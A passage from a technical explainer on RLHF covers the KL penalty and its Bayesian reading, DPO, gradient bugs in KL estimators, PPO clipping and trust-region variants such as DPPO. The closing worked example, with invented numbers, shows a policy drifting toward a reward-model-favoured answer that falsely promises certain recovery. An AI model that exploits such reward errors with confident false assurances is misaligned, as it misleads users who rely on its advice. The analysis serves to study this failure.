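The odds between the two responses change by a factor that depends only on β and the gap between their scores. For a gap of one point, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about $3\times10^{14}$ at β = 0.03. The reference model's probabilities for whole texts differ by similarly large factors. If fifteen tokens of the better response are each half as probable as their counterparts in the worse one, the reference model gives the worse response about 33,000 times the probability of the better one. At β = 0.1, a one-point lead does not quite offset that, so the worse response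 remains more probable.

The best policy keeps the relative odds of two equally scored responses the same as under the reference model, so it preserves variety among equally rated answers. When β is small, though, even a slight difference in scores changes the odds a lot. At β = 0.03, a gap of 0.1 points multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by 28, and a reward model's scores are rarely accurate to a tenth of a point.

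A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the best policy $\pi^*$, however high its score. Zhao points out that a neural language model usually gives every token some probability, so an unlikely text has an extremely small probability rather than zero. The best policy approaches the reference model as β grows, while a β near zero concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce.

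### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the reference model as the prior over responses and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood, up to a constant. The evidence is the assumption that the response is good, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

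If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and β is small, $\pi^*$ is almost exactly the reference model conditioned on being correct. It keeps the reference model's correct answers in the same proportions and drops the rest. By the rule for dropping responses, the KL divergence from the reference model is $-\log 0.3=1.2$ nats for a prompt that the reference model gets right 30% of the time, and 6.9 nats for one that it gets right once in a thousand attempts.

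On this reading, training is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too large to compute by adjusting a simpler distribution to fit it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes two divergences. The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference model, while the full objective measures its divergence from the posterior, up to a constant and the factor β. In a successful run, the divergence from the reference model grows from zero as the divergence from the posterior shrinks.

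The Bayesian reading explains why there is a penalty, since the calculation needs a prior, and why the penalty is a log-ratio, but not how large β should be. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the evidence. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a scale for "modest". A one-point gap in reward means that labelers prefer the better response with odds of 2.7 to 1, and at β = 1 the policy's odds of giving that response over the other rise by the same factor. At β = 0.1 they rise by the tenth power of that factor, as if ten independent labelers had all preferred the same response. So when researchers use small values of β, as they often do, they treat a learned score as much stronger evidence than one person's comparison.

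*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same formula and solves it for the score, as in the proof above. Estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels from that difference. The chance that a labeler prefers one response then depends only on β and on how far training has changed the log-probability of each response. DPO takes the reward model's loss, replaces each score with β times the log-ratio, and trains the policy on it directly. If β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the preferred response's probability by 2.72 and divided the rejected one's by 2.72, the policy implies a score gap of 0.2, or a 55% chance that a labeler would choose the preferred response.

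### How close PPO comes to the optimum

Training may not find the best policy, even though we have a formula for it. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in their experiment with a sentiment classifier, because they knew the reward function exactly. They estimated the reward that $\pi^*$ would earn by drawing a large number of continuations from the original model and weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Then they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO and compared its reward with this estimate at a range of KL values. After 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but more training largely closed the gap.

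This comparison was possible only at fairly small divergences. At larger ones, the original model almost never produces the texts that the optimal policy favors, so reweighting its samples would take too many of them. PPO's reward kept rising at those larger divergences, but it is unknown how far it was from the best possible reward.

Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on a similar task, in which GPT-2-large continued the openings of movie reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. They made 22 training runs across several methods, setting PPO's target KL divergence to 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats, and measured reward and divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model. Since the two methods have the same optimum, this result points to a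 weakness in PPO's optimization rather than in the objective. However, the comparison covers only one simple task, and DPO's inventors ran it themselves, although they did tune one of their PPO versions.

The formula therefore gives the direction of training and the point where it would eventually settle. A real run may stop well before that.

### Choosing and adjusting β

The simplest choice is a fixed β. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.03 on Reddit posts. With their rescaled scores and β = 0.1, a gain of one standard deviation would offset the penalty for moving ten nats from the original model.

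A fixed β sets a price, and the distance that the policy travels at that price can vary. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}},\qquad e=\frac{\text{measured KL}}{\text{target KL}}-1$$

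Here $e$ is the relative error, which the controller clips to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 6.6, the relative error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the measured KL is 9 nats, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. At that rate, β doubles in 35 steps, and a full run had about 2,000 steps. The target was 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones, both about 24 tokens long.

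With a target KL divergence, the scale of the scores no longer matters. If every score doubles, the controller eventually doubles β too, and the best policy at that divergence stays the same. This makes a target in nats easier to reuse with another reward model than a value of β, provided that the responses are of similar length. But researchers no longer choose how much the score must rise to justify each extra nat of divergence. If the policy is under its target, β keeps falling until the policy moves further from the original model, even if a large move raises the score only slightly.

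A KL target also limits only the average divergence over prompts, so a run at 10 nats may have moved 2 nats on one prompt and 30 on another. The software measures the divergence only on the training prompts, so neither scheme directly limits changes on other prompts.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

The software estimates the divergence from the responses that the policy has just written. It passes each response through the frozen reference model, reads off the probability of every token, and compares these with the policy's own probabilities. Three estimates are common. If $\rho$ stands for $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, they are:

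- K1, the plain log-ratio: $\log\rho$
- K2, half its square: $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$
- K3, the log-ratio with a correction: $\log\rho+1/\rho-1$

K1 is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy generates something less likely than it was under the original model. K3 is also correct on average, because $1/\rho$ averages one over the policy's responses. It is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. K2 is slightly wrong on average but has a smaller error than K1 when there are few samples.

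Differentiating a good estimate of the divergence doesn't always give a good gradient, and Tang and Munos found this mistake in widely used code. The policy's probabilities affect the divergence in two ways. They appear inside the log-ratio, and they determine how often each response occurs. Code that differentiates the estimate as a loss captures only the effect inside the log-ratio, because the software cannot differentiate through the random sampling of tokens. If the code instead subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number, the policy gradient captures only the effect on how often each response occurs.

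With K1, the first effect averages to zero because the policy's average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero, which is also why a baseline averages to zero. The second effect is therefore the entire gradient. Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, so K1 belongs in the reward, where early RLHF work with PPO put it.

In the example with two responses, the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the true divergence is 0.193 nats. Suppose training adjusts the gap between A's logit and B's. The true slope of the divergence with respect to that gap is 0.222, so a correct penalty pushes the policy back toward the reference model with that strength.

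| Estimate | Value if the policy draws A | Value if it draws B | Average | Slope, estimate in the reward | Slope, estimate in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Of the six combinations, only K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss give the correct gradient. K2 is the only estimate with the wrong average, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient. K3 in the loss pushes the policy in the right direction with the wrong strength, because it follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign. Its penalty is largest when the policy samples B, the response that has become too rare, so the update makes B even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference model.

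Tang and Munos list the libraries TRL and Open Instruct among the affected projects, along with the published pseudocode for GRPO, which differentiates K3 as a loss. They call this a bug and say it restrains the model only incidentally, because the restraint comes entirely from the correction term in K3.

A second error is to compute a separate loss for each token and add them up, as many programs do. This sum leaves out how an early token affects the later divergences by changing which tokens follow. The correct multiplier for a token's gradient is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. PPO avoids most of this problem when each token's share of the penalty is part of its reward, because the advantage of an early token already includes the rewards that follow it.

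### What the errors do in training

Tang and Munos first tried the estimates on an artificial problem with 100 possible responses and one logit for each, and repeated every run 100 times. When the only aim was to bring the policy back to the reference model, K1 in the loss let the divergence grow, because the parameters drifted at random. K3 in the loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, K3 in the loss led to the policy that is best under the opposite divergence, which differs from $\pi^*$. The correct gradient didn't reach $\pi^*$ exactly either. It stopped some way off with four samples per update and came closer with 16 and 64.

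With real language models, the result depended on how far apart the two models were. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics with β = 0.001, and K3 in the loss gave about the same reward per nat of divergence as the correct version. The two divergences are nearly equal when the models are close together. They then used the penalty alone to train an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter model. These two models started far apart, and K3 in the loss made little progress. The versions that accounted for later tokens learned fastest.

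In a broader test, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with a reward for a correct final answer. To keep the comparison simple, they used RLOO, which has no value model, with five responses per problem. They tried K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and used three random seeds. They tested the final models on two sets of mathematics problems, and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions to see whether the gains carried over.

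| Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | wrong | stable |

Training collapsed with K3 in the reward, which is consistent with the wrong sign in the two-response example. Training with K1 in the loss should behave like training with no penalty. Sometimes it did, but Llama's training was unstable at three of the four values of β. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused this instability.

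Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better models. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its average scores were 6.2% higher on mathematics and 19.1% higher on the science questions than those of K3 in the loss (relative differences, not percentage points). With Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on science (3.7%). The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but the results don't support a general claim that it helps most on unfamiliar subjects. Shah and colleagues looked to the models' entropy and the KL divergence in the opposite direction for an explanation, but found none.

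The two K3 slopes in the table of estimates, −0.078 and 0.300, add up to the correct 0.222. Shah and colleagues used the same fact in a separate run with Qwen at β = 0.1, putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss. K3 in both places did better than K3 in the loss alone, and it did best of all the versions on the science questions. This is good evidence that the gradient matters, rather than some other property of K1. The study did not test K2, the one common estimate that works as a loss.

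Large training systems often keep updating the policy while other machines are still generating responses with an older version of it. In that case, none of the four placements gives a correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this setup with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic game and with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a small one (β = 0.005 in the arithmetic game) kept it stable when K1 was used in the reward or K3 in the loss.

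When the responses were fresh, however, a smaller β gave better results in the mathematics runs, and training with no penalty did best in a further test on predicting what programs output. These experiments therefore show how to apply the penalty correctly, but they are much weaker evidence for applying it at all. They also used answers that a program can check, so the penalty was not needed to guard against faulty ratings.

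### Words, weights and consequences

"Near the original model" could easily mean three other things, and the KL penalty measures none of them.

The KL divergence compares the policy's distribution over responses with the reference model's. It doesn't count changed words or require each new answer to stay close to a particular old one. If the reference model opens half its answers one way and half another, always using the second opening adds 0.69 nats, even if the two openings share no words. A single word can add far more. Always writing a word that the reference model would choose once in a million times adds 13.8 nats. The continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task show how different the text can be at a target of 10 nats. Given a passage in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station, the original model had one of them ask for an officer, while one continuation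 from the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, pleased to see them.

The KL divergence compares the models' output probabilities, not their parameters. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with all their connections, changes many weights but no probabilities, so the divergence is zero. Conversely, changing a single number can change the probability of nearly every response the model can write. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues divided the original model's logits by a temperature of 0.7 before training, which makes likely tokens more likely throughout. They treated the adjusted model as their starting point, so this change did not count toward the penalty.

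The penalty depends only on how the probabilities of responses change, so the score has to reflect any harm that could come from acting on a response. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, and the reference model answers "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time. A policy that answers "Yes" half the time has moved 0.51 nats from the reference model. A policy that starts every answer with a polite phrase that the reference model used once in a thousand answers has moved 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 reward points for the dangerous change and 0.69 for the harmless one.

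## Staying near the previous step: clipping and one round of PPO

"Proximal" in Proximal Policy Optimization means near the sampling model, which is the policy as it stood when it wrote the current batch of responses. In each round of training, the policy writes a batch, PPO updates the policy several times on that batch, and the updated policy becomes the sampling model for the next round. PPO itself restrains only how far the policy moves within a round. The KL penalty, a separate addition for language models, penalizes distance from the reference model, which never changes.

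| | Near the sampling model | Near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | the policy at the start of the round | the original model, usually after supervised fine-tuning |
| Replaced | every round | never |
| Purpose | keep one batch usable for several updates | keep the text fluent and within the range where the reward model is reliable |
| Method | clipping, with limit ε | KL penalty, with coefficient β |

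Suppose a token has probability 0.30 under the reference model and 0.60 under the sampling model, and an update raises it to 0.66. The token is now 2.2 times as probable as it was under the reference model, but only 1.1 times as probable as it was at the start of the round. A typical clipping limit is a factor of 1.2, so the token is still within the limit.

### Small steps add up

In the earlier example with two responses, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose each round widens the gap between their logits by 0.1. After 14 rounds, A has a probability of 0.80. In every round, both probabilities stay between 0.92 and 1.05 times their previous values, so clipping has no effect. The KL divergence between the policy and its sampling model is at most 0.00125 nats in each round, and the 14 divergences sum to 0.015 nats. But the final policy is 0.196 nats from the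 reference model, 13 times that sum. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so repeated steps in the same direction produce a much larger divergence than the sum over the individual steps.

A rare token's probability can rise further. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 and gains 20% in every round reaches 0.24 after 30 rounds, and a full training run has thousands of rounds.

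Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, saw this happen when they reproduced the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models. Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model, for summaries of at most 53 tokens. At 50 nats, the average token was at least 2.6 times as probable as under the reference model. Some of the summaries left out spaces between words. Both runs used clipping with a limit of 0.2 and a KL penalty throughout. At β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards, but their total reward after the penalty was still higher than in the other runs.

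### Why each step has to be small

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. After one update, the batch is slightly out of date. The software could generate a new batch after every update, but generating text is slow, so PPO reuses the old one and corrects for the change with the probability ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

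Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling model, whereas in the formulas for K1, K2 and K3, ρ had the reference model in the denominator. If the sampling model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. A fresh batch would contain the token 1.5 times as often at that point in the text, so PPO gives it a weight of 1.5. The objective is the average of $\rho_t A_t$, where $A_t$ is the token's advantage. At the start of a round every ratio is 1, and the gradient of this average is the ordinary policy gradient.

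The correction adjusts for how often the policy chooses a token at a given point, but not for how often the policy reaches that point. The advantages are also out of date, because they depend on how the sampling model would have finished the response. And because a batch is finite, maximizing the average without limiting how far the policy can move exaggerates the effect of luck. If a token with a probability of 0.01 appears in only one response, and that response happened to score well, raising the token's probability to 1 multiplies its contribution to the average by 100.

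Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on how much damage these errors can do:

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$J$ is the policy's true performance, and $L$ is the performance predicted from the old data. The maximum is over all situations $s$ (for a language model, all partly written texts), $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is the discount on delayed rewards. The two sides are equal when the policy hasn't changed, so any change that raises the right-hand side also raises the policy's true performance. The sampling model comes first in this divergence, while the policy comes first in the RLHF penalty. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the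 guarantee holds in either direction.

Using the penalty coefficient $C$ from the bound would allow almost no change to the policy. With γ = 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so a divergence of 0.001 nats lowers the bound by about 40 times the largest advantage. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence per step. This method is called trust region policy optimization (TRPO), where the trust region is the set of policies within the limit.

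The original bound fails for language models because RLHF usually sets γ to 1, which makes $C$ infinite. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived a replacement for responses of at most $T$ tokens. It measures distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, or the amount of probability moved from some tokens to others. If the largest score is $\xi$ in absolute value and no next-token distribution changes by more than $D$, the error is at most $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$. For 500 tokens and a $D$ of 0.01, that limit is about 50 times $\xi$. The theory gives a reason to keep steps small, but at practical step sizes it doesn't guarantee that a step improves the policy.

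TRPO is also awkward to use. It needs approximate second derivatives, and it doesn't work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network in training) or with a policy and value model that share parameters. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tests two ways of getting similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps.

PPO can keep the policy near the sampling model either by clipping or by subtracting a penalty from the objective. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the sampling model. After each round, β doubles if the policy moved more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halves if it moved less than the target divided by 1.5. RLHF also has a coefficient called β, but it multiplies the distance from the original model.

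Schulman and colleagues compared clipping and KL penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping averaged 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The best adaptive KL penalty averaged 0.74 and the best fixed one 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than random. These policies were small networks that started from random weights, so the result is weak evidence about a pretrained language model.

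### The clipped objective

For each token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ by $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ by $1+\epsilon$. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Between them the two expressions are the same, and the token has its normal gradient. Outside them, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

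| Advantage | Ratio | ρA | Clipped ρA | Minimum | Effect of the token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises its probability |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers its probability |

In the two rows with no effect, the token's probability has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favors. The minimum is then a constant, so its gradient is zero. The objective therefore stops pushing a good token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and a bad token's probability down once it has fallen by 20%.

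In the other two rows, the token's probability has moved the wrong way. This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update that raises one token's probability may lower another's. The minimum keeps the gradient in these cases, so later updates can undo the mistake. If PPO used only the clipped expression, a good token whose ratio had fallen to 0.5 would have no gradient, and its ratio might stay at 0.5.

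Clipping removes a gradient but doesn't prevent the ratio from passing the limit. A single large update can take a ratio from 1.0 to 1.5, because the gradient is still present when the update begins. After that, updates for other tokens can push the ratio further, and the clipped term doesn't pull it back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats this missing pull as a main weakness of the method.

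The limit also applies to each token separately, not to the whole response. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.2 times as probable, the response becomes about 83 million times as probable, even though no token has passed the limit. The upper limit has no effect on tokens that already have a probability above 0.83, because a ratio of 1.2 would require a probability greater than 1. For example, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't exceed a ratio of 1.11.

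### One round, step by step

The settings here are those of Huang and colleagues, who followed the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues closely but chose their own learning rate.

1. Sample. The policy writes one response to each of 512 prompts. The software stores the probability of every token, and these stored values serve as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the rest of the round.
2. Score. The reward model gives each response one number, which the software reads off at the end marker. The reward model learned to score only at that marker, so a response without one gets a fixed score of −1. This also discourages the policy from running on.
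3. Subtract the penalty. The reference model assigns its own probabilities to the same tokens. Each token's reward is −β times the log of the ratio between the stored probability and the reference model's. For a token with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and β = 0.05, this is −0.035. The last token also gets the response's score.
4. Compute advantages. The value model forecasts the remaining reward at every token, and generalized advantage estimation (λ = 0.95, γ = 1) turns rewards and forecasts into advantages. The software then rescales the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
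5. Update. The software computes the policy's current token probabilities, forms the ratios, applies the clipped objective and takes a gradient step. It does this four times on the whole batch. The value model trains at the same time.
6. Refresh. The software discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

Clipping has no effect in the first of the four updates, because the policy is still identical to the sampling model and every ratio is 1. The software calculates the KL penalty once per round, in step 3, and uses the same numbers for all four updates. If those updates move the policy further from the reference model, the penalty doesn't reflect this until the next round.

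These steps use four networks: the policy and the value model, which are trained, and the reward model and the reference model, which stay fixed. The sampling model doesn't have to be kept as a fifth network, because its token probabilities are already stored. Four large networks take a lot of memory, so for their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, on machines with eight H100 processors, Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to ordinary computer memory. They started the value model as a copy of the reward model so its forecasts would be useful from the start.

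They also turned dropout off. Dropout makes a model give slightly different probabilities each time it processes the same text, so the ratios would differ from 1 before any training, and the KL penalty would be unreliable.

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Huang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a full run | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Responses per round | 1,024 for style tasks, 512 for summaries | 512 |
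| Rounds | about 1,950 or 3,900 | about 1,950 |
| Updates per round | 4 | 4 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0000141 or 0.0000071 | 0.000003 |
| β | fixed at 0.03 or 0.1, or adjusted to a target | 0.05 |
| Clipping limit ε | the software's default | 0.2 |

### Does a language model need clipping?

Ahmadian and colleagues also ran PPO on their Llama dialogue task with and without clipping, and the reward curves were almost the same. When they also removed the ratio and set λ to 1, which leaves a plain policy gradient with a value model as its baseline, the reward was slightly higher. Across all their model and dataset combinations, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. They conclude that a language model changes too slowly during fine-tuning to need clipping.

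Their settings also limited how much clipping could affect training. They took only two gradient steps per batch, and clipping can act only in the second. The learning rate was 0.000001, a third of what Huang and colleagues used. The experiment is good evidence that clipping is unnecessary when the policy already stays close to the model that generated the batch, but it doesn't test many updates per batch.

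More recent results are less favorable to dropping the limit. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without a limit, accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed, despite a very small learning rate. The main suspected cause is that large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. The ratios therefore differ from 1 even before the first update, and in the runs without a limit this mismatch grew until performance fell.

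The choice of starting probabilities also mattered. Many open-source systems recompute $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the training program and use the result as the ratio's denominator. In these tests, runs that did so also collapsed, including a version of an otherwise stable method in which Qi and colleagues changed only that detail. The limit has to apply to the distance from the probabilities that generated the text.

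To find the cause of the collapse, Qi and colleagues took a method with no limit and blocked only updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Blocking only those where the probability had fallen by 0.8 or more did not. The likely explanation is that heavily penalizing a token to which the model had given a high probability damages what it learned earlier. But ordinary clipping would have blocked the same updates, because a probability that falls by 0.5 has at least halved. The experiment therefore supports having some limit but doesn't show that PPO's limit is the wrong one.

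Yao and colleagues tried training without a limit in six settings, with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and different numerical precision. In some settings this worked very well, and adding the usual kind of limit made the results worse. In three of the six, performance dropped during training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on competition problems fell from 25% to 17%.

All of these collapses happened during training on mathematics with checkable answers, while Ahmadian and colleagues trained on summaries and short dialogue replies. Their result may still hold for RLHF of the original kind, with few updates per batch and matching software. None of these studies repeated the 2024 experiment with more reuse of each batch, which would show more directly where clipping begins to matter.

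### Is the ratio the right thing to limit?

The main argument of Qi and colleagues is that PPO limits the wrong quantity. They compare two changes:

| | Before | After | Ratio | Clipped at ε = 0.2? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | yes | 0.0099 |
| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | no | 0.19 |

PPO blocks further change to the rare token but allows it for the common one, although the common token's change moves 19 times as much probability. The common token's change also produces a larger KL divergence from the sampling model: 0.43 nats, compared with 0.036 for the rare token, if we treat all other tokens as a single alternative.

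The average of $|\rho-1|$ over all the tokens that the sampling model might draw is exactly twice the total variation. But PPO uses one drawn token at a time, which gives a very noisy estimate of that average. The noise may not matter much in a video game with a few possible actions, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very improbable. In a sample of text from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less when the model drew them.

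Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's one-sided rule but limits how far the next-token distribution can move. It removes a token's gradient only if the distribution has moved past that limit and the ratio is moving away from 1 in the rewarded direction. Computing the distance over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi-\pi_{\text{old}}|$. With a limit of 0.15, the rare token's change is within the limit and the common token's is not. A more detailed version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

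A separate test supports the claim about rare tokens. In training with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, clipping mostly affected tokens with probabilities below 0.15. Exempting tokens below 0.1 from both clipping limits made training noticeably faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens helped little, and removing only the lower one led to fast early progress, then a decline as the policy's output lost its variety. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a common remedy, does almost nothing for a very rare token, because it lets a probability of 0.0001 rise to 0.000128 instead of 0.00012.

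In five larger mathematics experiments with Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper limit and reached higher scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The competing methods were often unstable. Qi and colleagues also ran two experiments closer to RLHF, with open-ended prompts and a learned reward model. DPPO again raised the reward faster and further than GRPO, though a higher learned reward doesn't by itself mean better answers. All the main comparisons were with methods that have no value model, so they test PPO's clipping rule but not the complete PPO algorithm of the early RLHF papers.

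Two follow-up papers from June 2026 accept the criticism of the ratio and find further faults in DPPO. They share authors with the original paper, so they aren't independent confirmation. Yao and colleagues object that DPPO, like PPO, only switches a gradient off. They replace the switch with a weight that shrinks as the token's probability moves away from its starting value:

$$w=1-\frac{|\pi-\pi_{\text{old}}|}{\delta}$$

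If δ is 0.15, a token that has moved 0.075 in the rewarded direction has half its normal gradient, and at 0.15 it has none. At 0.30 the weight is −1, so the gradient reverses and pulls the token back. For a token that has moved the wrong way, the minus sign becomes a plus, which strengthens the correction. This method matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings tested. A version that used the weight only beyond DPPO's limit did about equally well, which suggests that most of the gain comes from pulling tokens back.

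Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to using the same limit at every position in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. A change to an early token alters the text that all later tokens depend on, so their error bound weights each token in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. In a 500-token response, a shift at the first token counts 499 times as much as the same shift at the 499th. Their method sets tighter limits early in the response. It also keeps a running average of how far the distributions have moved at earlier tokens, and allows less movement at the next token when that average is high. They report the best average AIME scores among the methods they compared, across several model sizes. The running average restarts with every response and measures movement from the current sampling model, so it doesn't limit how far the policy drifts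 from the reference model over many rounds.

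## A worked example: small edits to a low-rated answer

Suppose a language model can give only five answers to the question "Why are my plant's leaves turning yellow?", and half the time it insults the user. A real model could give far more answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Response | Probability in the reference model | Reward-model score | A careful person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
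| A | You are overwatering it, idiot. | 0.50 | −2 | −2 |
| B | You are overwatering it. | 0.30 | +1 | +1 |
| C | You are probably overwatering it. Let the soil dry out. | 0.15 | +2 | +2 |
| D | Yellow leaves can have several causes… (a full diagnosis) | 0.001 | +3 | +3 |
| E | You are overwatering it. Stop and it will certainly recover. | 0.049 | +2.5 | −1 |

The last column shows scores from a careful person who knows about plants. They match the reward model's except on E, where the promised recovery may not happen. Training uses only the reward model's scores.

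### Five new probabilities

The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so they add up to one. At β = 1, the products are:

- A: $0.50\times e^{-2}=0.50\times0.135=0.068$
- B: $0.30\times e^{1}=0.30\times2.718=0.815$
- C: $0.15\times e^{2}=0.15\times7.389=1.108$
- D: $0.001\times e^{3}=0.001\times20.09=0.020$
- E: $0.049\times e^{2.5}=0.049\times12.18=0.597$

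They add up to 2.61. Dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities: 0.026, 0.313, 0.425, 0.008 and 0.229. The same calculation with a stronger and a weaker penalty gives the other columns:

| | Original | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (insult) | 0.500 | 0.295 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| B (plain) | 0.300 | 0.374 | 0.313 | 0.010 |
| C (hedged, with advice) | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.425 | 0.262 |
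| D (full diagnosis) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| E (false promise) | 0.049 | 0.089 | 0.229 | 0.633 |
| KL divergence, nats | 0 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this formula as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. "Preserving" fits the β = 4 column well, where the insult still appears almost three times in ten. It fits less well at β = 0.25, where the original order of the five responses is nearly reversed.

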